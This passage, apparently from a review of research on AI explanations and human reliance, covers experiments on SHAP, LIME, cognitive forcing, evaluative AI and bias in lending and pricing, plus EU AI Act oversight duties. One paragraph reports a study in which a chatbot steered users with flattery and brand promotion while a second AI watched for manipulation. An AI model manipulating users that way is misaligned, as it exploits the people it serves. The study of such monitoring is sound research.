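People's reactions to an explanation depend partly on what they already believe. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, seeing that a prediction depended on race lowered fairness ratings only among people who already objected to using race. A loan officer might already believe, for example, that self-employed people are bad risks, and an explanation might correct or harden that belief. To find out which, researchers have to measure people's beliefs before they see any explanations and again after they stop seeing them.

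### Learning from a model's reasons

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. In each round they received 10 units of money and read ten facts about a borrower, such as how patient, competitive or agreeable they were. Participants could keep the 10 units or invest them, which returned 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

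Participants judged 10 borrowers on their own, then 20 others with an AI's predictions, then the first 10 again without the AI. One group saw LIME scores alongside the predictions. Nobody received feedback between rounds.

The scores showed that the model relied most on competitiveness, which counted against repayment, and patience, which counted in favour. Agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most, hardly affected the model's predictions. While the scores were on screen, people gave 240% more weight to competitiveness, 95% more to patience and 45% less to agreeableness. Afterwards, they still gave competitiveness 149% more weight and patience 59% more than at the start, but they went back to relying on agreeableness. Predictions without scores had no significant lasting effect on the weight people gave to any trait.

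Bauer and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias, because participants already counted competitiveness against borrowers and remembered the lesson that agreed with that belief. But a long bar on a chart may also be easier to remember than a missing one. The first experiment can't separate these two interpretations, because the scores that contradicted the strong belief were also near zero.

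The lessons also made people worse at the game.

| Share of decisions that earned the most | Alone, before | With AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and LIME scores | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Most of the damage came from decisions about very competitive borrowers who the model predicted would repay. People who saw the scores overruled 46.5% of these predictions, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The model's prediction already counted competitiveness against these borrowers, but their other traits outweighed it. Participants counted it against them again. A loan officer could do the same if a model recommended approving a self-employed applicant with large savings. She might see "self-employed" marked as a negative, take it as confirmation of her own doubts and refuse the loan.

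In most of the experiments described so far, explanations made people rely on the AI more, but here they made people rely on it too little. When an explanation lists several reasons, readers can pick out the one they believe and ignore what the reasons add up to.

### Beliefs that agree and beliefs that conflict

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Bauer and colleagues asked 153 property professionals to estimate prices per square metre for German flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), balcony (present or absent), and the district's share of Green voters. The experts first used sliders to say how many euros each feature added or took away. They then priced eight more flats with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP scores, and set the sliders again.

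Experts who saw SHAP scores moved their sliders by €299 on average, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. Bauer and colleagues treat each new belief as a mixture of the old belief and the explanation:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × SHAP score

If a is 0.75, an expert who thought a balcony added €400 and then saw a score of €800 would now say €500. The explanations had about this effect, shifting an estimated 25 percentage points of weight from the old belief to the score.

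To test for confirmation bias, the researchers separated scores with the same sign as the expert's old belief from scores with the opposite sign. The table shows how much the new belief rose, in euros, for each extra euro in the score.

| | Score disagreed with old belief | Score agreed with old belief |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Beliefs held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
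| Beliefs held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Explanations corrected beliefs that they contradicted, but they had about 50% more influence when they agreed with the expert's belief. The expert's confidence seems to have mattered only when the explanation disagreed, so the loan officer who is most certain that self-employed borrowers default would learn the least from an explanation that contradicts this belief. The finding about confidence is tentative, because a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could account for the difference between confident and unconfident beliefs.

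The experiment also defines agreement loosely. An expert who thinks a balcony adds €1,000 and sees a score of €200 counts as confirmed, even though learning from that score would lower their estimate. The experiment therefore shows that people learn selectively, which is a little different from showing that their beliefs become more extreme. Selective learning can also be rational. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give a score the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. That holds if the person knows how reliable the model is, but an expert who is unsure may reasonably take a surprising score as a sign that the model is poor.

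In their last task, the experts applied their new beliefs to another market. They priced one flat without help in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market. In the scores for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters had added about €650 and a low share had subtracted about €610.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
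| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions earlier | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP scores earlier | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Only the experts who had seen scores priced the two kinds of district very differently. About 59 experts had seen them, and each gave a single estimate for Chemnitz, so these averages come from small groups. The difference for districts with many Green voters was not statistically significant by the usual standard. These experts' estimates were also no less accurate than those of the other groups, so the experiment shows that they applied what they had learned to Chemnitz, but not that this did harm.

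Bauer and colleagues warn that the same process could entrench discrimination. If a hiring model occasionally marked an applicant down for being a woman, recruiters who already doubt women's productivity would take this as proof, while other recruiters would not change their minds, so the two groups' views would diverge. They did not test this, and in Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, people who read explanations seemed to move away from the AI's gender bias.

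*The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied people who classified news articles with help from a GPT model. Participants' political leanings had little effect on their decisions. The most persuasive explanations pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article, and participants grew more confident even when the AI's answer differed from the reference label.

### First impressions of a system

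People also form beliefs about the AI itself. Anchoring, or relying too heavily on whatever comes first, can happen with a single piece of advice or with the first few uses of a system. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats an AI's decision as an anchor that stops people from exploring alternatives.

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested how first impressions affected 110 students. The students used a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The tool recognised some foods and actions well and others badly. Half the students began with rules it handled well, and the other half with rules it handled badly. About half of each group also saw explanations, which marked the relevant parts of each video and listed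 what the tool had detected there, with its confidence.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes when checking the rules, probably because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated its strengths. Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes or the effect of seeing strengths or weaknesses first, but with fewer than 30 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

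Students who saw the model's weaknesses first also said they used its explanations less. A bank that introduces its model to loan officers with a batch of easy applications may therefore create trust that later explanations don't correct. If it starts with the model's failures, the officers may stop reading the explanations.

### Explanations as a remedy for anchoring

Other researchers have proposed using explanations to counter reasoning errors. In 2019 Wang, Yang, Abdul and Lim published a framework for matching an explanation's design to the way its user reasons. According to the summary in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl and colleagues, 2023), Wang and colleagues argued that people who fix on an early answer tend to look for support for it and stop too soon. Feature attributions could prompt them to consider other answers by contrasting the inputs. For example, a doctor who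 suspects flu might see that the absence of fatigue counts against it and reconsider.

Haag and colleagues tested this idea with used cars. In their main experiment, participants saw six real advertisements with asking prices and estimated what each car was worth. One group had no help. A second saw a traffic light that compared the asking price with a model's estimate. The light was green if the two were within 10% of each other, yellow if they were within 20%, and red otherwise. A third group saw a SHAP plot of how the car's features affected the model's estimate, and a fourth saw both.

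The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the asking price. The table compares the groups with people who had no help.

| | Fairly priced cars (green) | Overpriced cars (red) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | €1,917 closer to asking price | €459 further away |
| SHAP plot | €714 closer | €1,011 closer |
| Both | €2,659 closer | €114 further away |

Haag and colleagues conclude that the traffic light, with or without the plot, reduces anchoring on unfair prices. The SHAP plot alone had no significant effect on anchoring. The evidence that the light reduces it is also weak. The light's effect differed significantly between overpriced and fairly priced cars, but mainly because a green light drew people towards the asking price. On overpriced cars, people with the light ended up only slightly further from the asking price than people with no help, although those prices were about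 €2,300 and €6,000 above the model's estimates. Adding the plot made that difference even smaller. None of the three kinds of help made the estimates significantly more accurate.

In a second experiment, which left out the asking prices, the average error was about €660 lower with the SHAP plot, a difference just short of statistical significance. An irrelevant anchor, an advertisement for a €60,000 garage on the same page, raised the average estimate from about €9,400 to €10,400, and it affected people who saw the plot as much as those who did not.

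In the later meta-analysis, Haag cites this work as evidence that explanations can reduce cognitive biases, and contrasts the 2019 framework with the harmful effects that Bauer and colleagues found. The car experiments give little support to the claim that explanations reduce bias, because if anything helped, it was a direct verdict on the anchor. A red light signals that the price is too high, whereas a buyer who sees a plot showing that mileage lowered the car's value still has to work that out.

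The two sets of experiments also differed in what they tested and when. In the car experiments, someone else supplied the number used as an anchor, and people gave their estimates while the help was still on screen. Bauer and colleagues studied general rules that people already held, and measured those rules again after showing people many explanations and then taking them away. An explanation might immediately reduce the influence of one asking price but still strengthen a mistaken rule over months of use. No experiment described here followed the same people long enough to observe both effects.

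### When existing beliefs help

People also use their prior beliefs to catch an AI's mistakes. A feature attribution shows what the model relied on, but readers can object only if they have some idea of what it should have relied on. For example, the students who noticed the snow behind the wolf already knew that a snowy background doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI to predict incomes and to classify short biographies. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation relied on something they considered irrelevant or misread, and when they thought the case was a kind that AI handles badly.

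Feature attributions increased overreliance and did not make participants more accurate than they were without AI. But when people saw two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, they relied on wrong advice less and outperformed both the AI and people working alone. These examples interfered less with people's own reasoning and sometimes showed that the AI had been wrong about a similar case. Some of the benefit may come from the true answers, which feature attributions do not include. The group was small, and it was unusual in that 73% had graduate degrees and most had often used machine learning or were experts in it. Loan officers may have less reliable intuitions than these participants about where a model fails.

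### Explanations fitted to the reader

If people accept reasons that match their own, a designer can choose reasons to suit each reader, and may have good motives for doing so. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared six styles of explanation and recommends adapting them to the person and the context, because it found that how people value them depends on both. But people may value an explanation because it matches what they already believe.

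In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested how tailoring an AI's explanations to people's own criteria affects their decisions. They inferred the criteria that each of 167 participants used, then varied how closely the explanations matched them. Participants did a task with objective answers, a task that was a matter of taste or opinion, and a high-stakes task. In the first two, people agreed with the AI's advice more often as the match became closer. In the high-stakes task, a closer match mainly improved how people rated the explanations and did not improve their decisions. Closer matching also made participants more alike in how easily the AI swayed them, so differences between people offered less protection against its influence.

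Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode. One loan officer cares most about job security and another about savings. A language model could generate an explanation for the first officer that cites the applicant's short contract, and one for the second that cites her low savings. Both facts might be true, and both officers might agree with the refusal, but neither would have read that the postcode was the reason. Each officer would also become more convinced that their preferred criterion works.

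Participants in the experiment found inaccurate but well-matched explanations much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the subjective one, and they generally expected anyone who used such explanations to disclose it. Disclosure may not be enough, however. Goyal's participants knew that the model was biased, and some still followed it.

### Overrating one's understanding

Readers may also misjudge how much an explanation has taught them. Psychologists call a general form of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after asking people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding highly at first because they mistook familiarity with the parts for knowledge of the mechanism. They lowered their ratings after trying and failing to write out, step by step, how the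 devices worked.

A chart of income, debts and job history could create the same feeling about a loan model. The officer recognises every item and follows each bar, yet she may not know what the model would do if the applicant's income were £2,000 higher. Asking her to predict the model's output for new cases would test whether she does.

After students had used the video tool, Nourani and colleagues asked them to predict whether it would match each of 12 still images to a search, and to say whether they were confident in each prediction. Students who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time and the others 60.1%, when guessing would give 50%. But those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident. This difference in confidence was clearest among students who had encountered the tool's weaknesses first, so explanations seem to have removed a justified doubt. Students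 with explanations also ran fewer searches for each rule. They may have worked more efficiently or stopped investigating sooner, and their error rates did not clearly support either interpretation.

This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't fully test the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil described. In a full test, students would have rated their understanding, explained how the tool worked, and then rated their understanding again. The result fits the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, in which explanations strengthened people's sense of understanding the AI, and the medical experiments in which explanations made students and dermatologists more confident.

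People can also keep using an AI's reasons after the AI is taken away, as the property experts studied by Bauer and colleagues did. If loan officers do this without noticing, written justifications of their decisions would be a weak check on the model, because an officer might repeat the model's argument as her own and neither she nor her manager could tell.

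## Trials of other ways to present AI advice

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw a verdict and its reasons together and could accept both without much thought. Researchers have also tried delaying the advice, giving evidence without a verdict, and using models simple enough to read. Even if such a change reduces overreliance, it may not improve judgement. A loan officer who starts ignoring half of the model's advice at random will follow half as much wrong advice, but also half as much right advice, and will be no better at telling them apart.

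### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on people using AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

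In one trial, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient in the photograph and suggested replacing a different one. Its explanations showed how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar its flavour was.

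Some workers had no AI. Others saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI's confidence was low. In one of the three forcing designs, workers answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the other two, they waited 30 seconds for the advice or clicked a button to see it. Each worker tried two of the arrangements.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
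|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once found the right ingredient 41 percentage points less often than people without AI. Forcing narrowed that gap by 19 points, and its three designs did not differ significantly. People accepted the AI's whole wrong answer 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

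Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. If people had simply ignored the AI more often, the same 19-point gain on the questions it got wrong would have come with a loss of about 15 points on the questions it got right, not 5. Forcing therefore seems to have improved people's judgement as well as reducing their use of the AI. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the 5-point loss nearly cancelled the 19-point gain.

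Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. On a five-point scale, average liking was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, and average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it. Chance could explain both differences. The trade-off is based on correlations showing that people who did better when the AI was wrong liked and trusted it less, but people who notice an AI's mistakes have reason to like it less whatever the interface.

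The benefits may also be greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%, respectively), so the gap in benefit was modest. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in the trait also gained more from explanations without recommendations.

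### When extra effort adds little

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing in conversations with a chatbot that tried to steer 150 people towards particular choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A second AI watched for manipulation. Without a warning, people made the choice the chatbot promoted 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they made that choice 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates.

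The written reply brought no detectable benefit, but with about 30 people in each group, this result doesn't show that it did harm. The measure covered only choices that the chatbot was manipulating, so it can't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

Another way to make people think is to give them only some of the AI's reasons and leave them to work out the rest. But *AI Watchdog* cites research in which these partial explanations reduced overreliance less than full ones did. One would expect this if people catch mistakes by checking, because a partial explanation takes more work to check. Someone who sees only half of a path through a maze, for example, has to solve the other half before she can tell whether the path works.

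Making people decide first also has a drawback, because it may protect confident answers whether they are right or wrong. In the puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who were surer of their first answers were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. In the dermatology experiments, people who answered before seeing the advice were generally less likely to defer to it. But deciding first would also make it easier for a loan officer who is sure that self-employed people default to keep that belief.

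Showing people where models disagree may work better because it gives them something to compare. *Dissenting Explanations* uses the fact that equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same case. When people who had to spot fake reviews saw a conflicting prediction with its own explanation, they relied less on the model, and their overall accuracy did not fall. A bank could show its officers a second model's explanation for approval beside the first model's explanation for refusal, but the second model would need to be about as good as the first.

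Raees and Papangelis also list second opinions and cognitive forcing among the changes that improved reliance on AI. Feature attributions, examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect in the experiments they reviewed. However, they cite only one experiment in support of forcing, and forcing failed in the chatbot experiment, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

### Evidence without a recommendation

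Miller (2023) thinks cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough, as he explains in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He imagines two wise friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it. Of more than 100 people Miller surveyed at a talk, only three preferred Bluster. Ordinary explainable AI resembles Bluster, and cognitive forcing only delays the AI's recommendation.

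Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, and the system narrows these to three. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change as evidence against. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way.

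The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The best formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation helps little with this, because it mostly supports the recommended answer.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on "weight of evidence", a measure of how strongly a fact favours one possibility over another. For a loan it would be:

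weight = log [ P(fact | default) / P(fact | repayment) ]

Suppose 30% of people who default have temporary contracts, compared with 15% of people who repay. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm, 0.69, is the weight of a temporary contract. This weight is positive, so a temporary contract is evidence for default. If 20% of people who default have large savings, compared with 60% of people who repay, the weight of large savings is −1.10, so large savings are evidence against default. An officer would see both the evidence for default and the evidence against it.

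People who used this kind of evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who received recommendations. Since accuracy rose overall, the design did more than make people use the AI less.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort. He recommends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider, so it suits a large business loan better than a queue of credit card applications. The evidence can also carry social bias. If a bank's past data link women's colleges with default, the system will list attendance at one as evidence against an applicant, even though it makes no recommendation.

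### The same accuracy with different errors

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two approaches using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell cases apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. The first quantity is sensitivity, written d′, and the second is the threshold, written c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

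H is the hit rate, the share of real cases that someone identifies. F is the false alarm rate, the share of other cases that they wrongly identify as real. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% about 0.5 and 84% about 1. Shares below 50% become negative, so 31% becomes about −0.5 and 16% about −1.

In an invented example, a loan officer judges 200 applicants, half of whom would default. Identifying a defaulter counts as a hit, and refusing someone who would repay counts as a false alarm.

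| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused (of 100) | 69 | 84 |
| Good payers refused (of 100) | 16 | 31 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 153 | 153 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The recommendation has lowered the amount of evidence the officer needs before refusing someone, so she turns away almost twice as many people who would have repaid. She still tells good applicants from bad ones just as well as before, so a study that reported only accuracy would find no difference. The same arithmetic can reveal social bias. If the left-hand column described her decisions about men and the right-hand column her decisions about women, she would be equally accurate for both sexes while holding women to a harsher standard.

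Benk and Miller gave 290 participants word puzzles. In each puzzle, participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. One group had no AI, and the others had help from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. Each of these groups saw either a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or evidence with no recommendation.

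The groups differed significantly in their thresholds, but not in accuracy or sensitivity. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation, 0.21 lower with the exploration tools and 0.34 lower with an explanation. With evidence alone it was 0.09 lower, which could be chance. People with bare or explained recommendations also lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller call them experts, although all the participants were lay people.

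The explained recommendation shifted the threshold most, which fits the earlier evidence that reasons persuade people. A lower threshold is not necessarily worse, because the baseline of 1.16 was very cautious and made people miss many real themes. If the theme is present in half of the puzzles and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is 0, and the recommendations moved people towards it. People did not become more accurate, so they were exchanging one kind of error for another. Whether that is harmful depends on how bad each error is, and an applicant who loses a loan may judge this differently from a bank that loses money.

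Evidence without a recommendation therefore kept people's standards close to what they would have been with no AI. It did not make people more accurate, and they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 when given only a recommendation. Le and colleagues found an accuracy gain that this study did not, perhaps because the tasks and the form of the evidence differed.

### Models that people can read

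The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are readable by design instead of explaining black-box models. Post-hoc explanations are never completely faithful to the model, so some will be wrong, and users won't know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of well-organised, meaningful records, as in lending and criminal justice, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

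Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting rearrest in Broward County, Florida. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial program. Anyone who reads the list can see that it uses sex and can object. Proxies would still be hard to spot, because someone can understand a rule about postcodes without knowing who lives in them.

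Miller replies that a readable model still gives a recommendation. The officer can see how it reached "refuse", but she has to work out the case for approval herself.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether readable models help users. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

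People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its price estimates, so they did understand it. But they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at correcting the model when it badly mispriced an unusual flat, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, since someone busy following the arithmetic may not notice that the flat is odd.

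This weakens the claim that readable models help people catch errors in single cases. Much of Rudin's argument still holds, because an auditor can read a rule once, before the bank uses it, and have it changed. The experiments also compared a visible simple model with a hidden one, not with a complex model and a post-hoc explanation. For a bank worried about social bias, the main benefit of a readable model probably comes from that early inspection rather than from showing the rules to each loan officer.

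### Explaining only when the model is likely to be right

If explanations make people follow right and wrong advice more often, a system could explain only the advice that is likely to be right. The earlier formula for the net effect, with its gain G and loss L, gives the cut-off. If p is the chance that the model is right about a particular applicant, an explanation helps on average when:

p > L / (G + L)

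If G is 5 points and L is 15, as before, the bank should explain only recommendations that are more than 75% likely to be right.

The bank doesn't know p, so it has to use the model's stated confidence. That works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that advice given with 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. If such advice is right only 60% of the time, the bank will explain advice that it should have left unexplained. Overconfidence of this kind occurred in the law-question experiment, where the language model often gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

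Calibration also has to hold for each social group. If a model's confidence scores are as high for women as for men but its predictions are less accurate for women, the bank will explain the model's advice equally often for both sexes and mislead officers more often about women.

Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining only the most confident advice, above the 85th percentile, would be worth $2.42 billion a year, a third more than explaining everything. They calculated this from their experiment with medical students and did not test the policy itself. The estimate is hard to reconcile with their results. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, so on average they helped whenever the AI had more than about a 44% chance of being right. Even if the AI were always right in the most confident 15% of cases, explaining only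 those would raise accuracy across all cases by about 0.9 points (0.15 × 6.3), much less than the 3.3 points from explaining everything. The policy could do better only if explanations were far more useful in confident cases than in the rest.

Selective explanation is therefore most justified where explaining wrong advice does much more harm than explaining right advice does good. Even there, officers may learn that an explanation means the model is confident and stop reading it. If they treat the explanation only as a sign of approval, the bank might as well show the confidence score instead.

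### Designs tested on social bias

Most of these experiments used meals, puzzles or flats, so they can't show whether a design makes people treat social groups more equally. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* did test this. Clinicians and lay people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies. They had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police. For each call, the researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

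Recommendations from a biased AI swayed both clinicians and lay people. When the AI instead gave a descriptive flag, which pointed out a risk without recommending whom to call, people kept to their own unbiased decisions. The flag prevented the AI's bias from spreading, apparently by reducing the AI's influence. People might also disregard a fair model's flag about a real danger, and if their own judgements had been prejudiced, the flag would have left that prejudice in place.

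In two experiments with real-world data, Li and Fan, in *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, rewarded participants for finding and correcting biased predictions. In the first, the reward reduced bias without lowering accuracy, compared with a control group, so participants were doing more than ignoring the model. The second experiment compared this reward with one for accuracy, and the bias reward worked better among people high in need for cognition.

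This is the opposite of the arrangement in Chan's lending experiment, where participants whose bonuses depended on repayment avoided explanations that might have revealed unfairness. To pay its officers for correcting bias, a bank would have to measure each officer's decisions by group, over enough applications that the reward was not decided by luck.

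## Explanations in practice and in law

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the task, the model and its errors. There is much less evidence on what explanations do once a bank, hospital or court uses them every day. Even so, European law already treats explanations as a protection against AI's mistakes.

### How data scientists use explanation tools

Data scientists use explanations to check models for flaws, so explanations can affect loan decisions before any loan officer sees one. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how well these checks work. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise on US census data. Eleven data scientists examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five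 used SHAP, and six used a readable model that plots each input's effect as a separate curve.

For one problem, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, imitating a clumsy way of filling in missing data, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion as noticing. One saw the jump on the chart, couldn't explain it and decided it "makes sense". On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

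Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts with the input names rearranged to make the least important inputs look the most important. The altered charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but didn't significantly change their ratings of whether it was ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it favourably. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. Some expected the tools to check for social bias automatically, which no such tool could do.

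One person, who saw false charts, listed being white among the signs of a high income and thought this made "actual sense". Another, who saw genuine charts, noticed that marital status was the top predictor and asked whether a bank should approve loans for married people but not single people. People who had used machine learning for longer were generally less willing to approve the model.

Everyone in both studies had a tool, so we can't tell from the results whether explanations helped or hindered the search for flaws. Most of the 11 people in the exercise also didn't know the data well, whereas a bank's own staff might quickly spot an odd age. Two later studies of practitioners, interviews by Krishna and colleagues and a 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, also found people relying on explanations they had no good way to check. But these studies recorded what practitioners said about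 their work and didn't measure whether their models became better or fairer.

### Evidence from working systems

Ud Din and colleagues write that hospitals make limited use of explainable AI in medical imaging, partly because developers involve clinicians too little. Only 12 of the 51 studies they reviewed appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians, so the people who would use the explanations may never see the evidence.

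*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts' use of scores that predict reoffending, reports that the scores have had modest or no effect on pretrial decisions and sentencing. This finding does not cover explanations of the scores. If judges mostly disregard the scores, explanations might make no difference, or they might persuade judges to follow advice they now ignore.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of explanations in a working hospital, court, child-welfare office, benefits agency or bank. To do that, an organisation would have to keep its model the same and randomly choose which staff see explanations. The MIT Solve competition comes closest, but it was a single round of screening, and people may respond differently after years with the same model.

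A trial in a bank would also have to be large. Suppose the model gives the wrong recommendation for 10% of applicants, and officers override 30% of these errors without explanations but only 20% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the bank would need about 290 wrong recommendations in each group of officers, or about 2,900 applications with explanations and 2,900 without. It would need roughly twice as many to detect the same difference for women and men separately. The bank would also have to learn which refusals were wrong, for example by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

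### Duties towards the person who decides

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to risk, and its high-risk category includes systems used in credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 13*, on transparency, requires these systems to be clear enough for the organisations using them to understand their outputs and use them appropriately. The Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

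Making officers aware of automation bias may not be enough. Guo and colleagues found that people lost accuracy mainly by following an AI's advice on questions where they should not have, and a general warning would do little to prevent that. The interpretation tools could make the problem worse, since explanations led people to follow more wrong advice in many experiments. Article 14 does not require anyone to compare officers' decisions with and without explanations. A bank could therefore install SHAP charts, warn its officers about automation bias and still make more wrong refusals than before.

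Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the decision to write the psychological concept of automation bias into law. They argue that the Act concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, if a bank allows its officers three minutes per application, they may have no time to question the model, however good the supplier's instructions are.

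The EU has also postponed these duties. The amending regulation, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, moves them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. Under a rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that introduces a loan model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might not have to comply at all.

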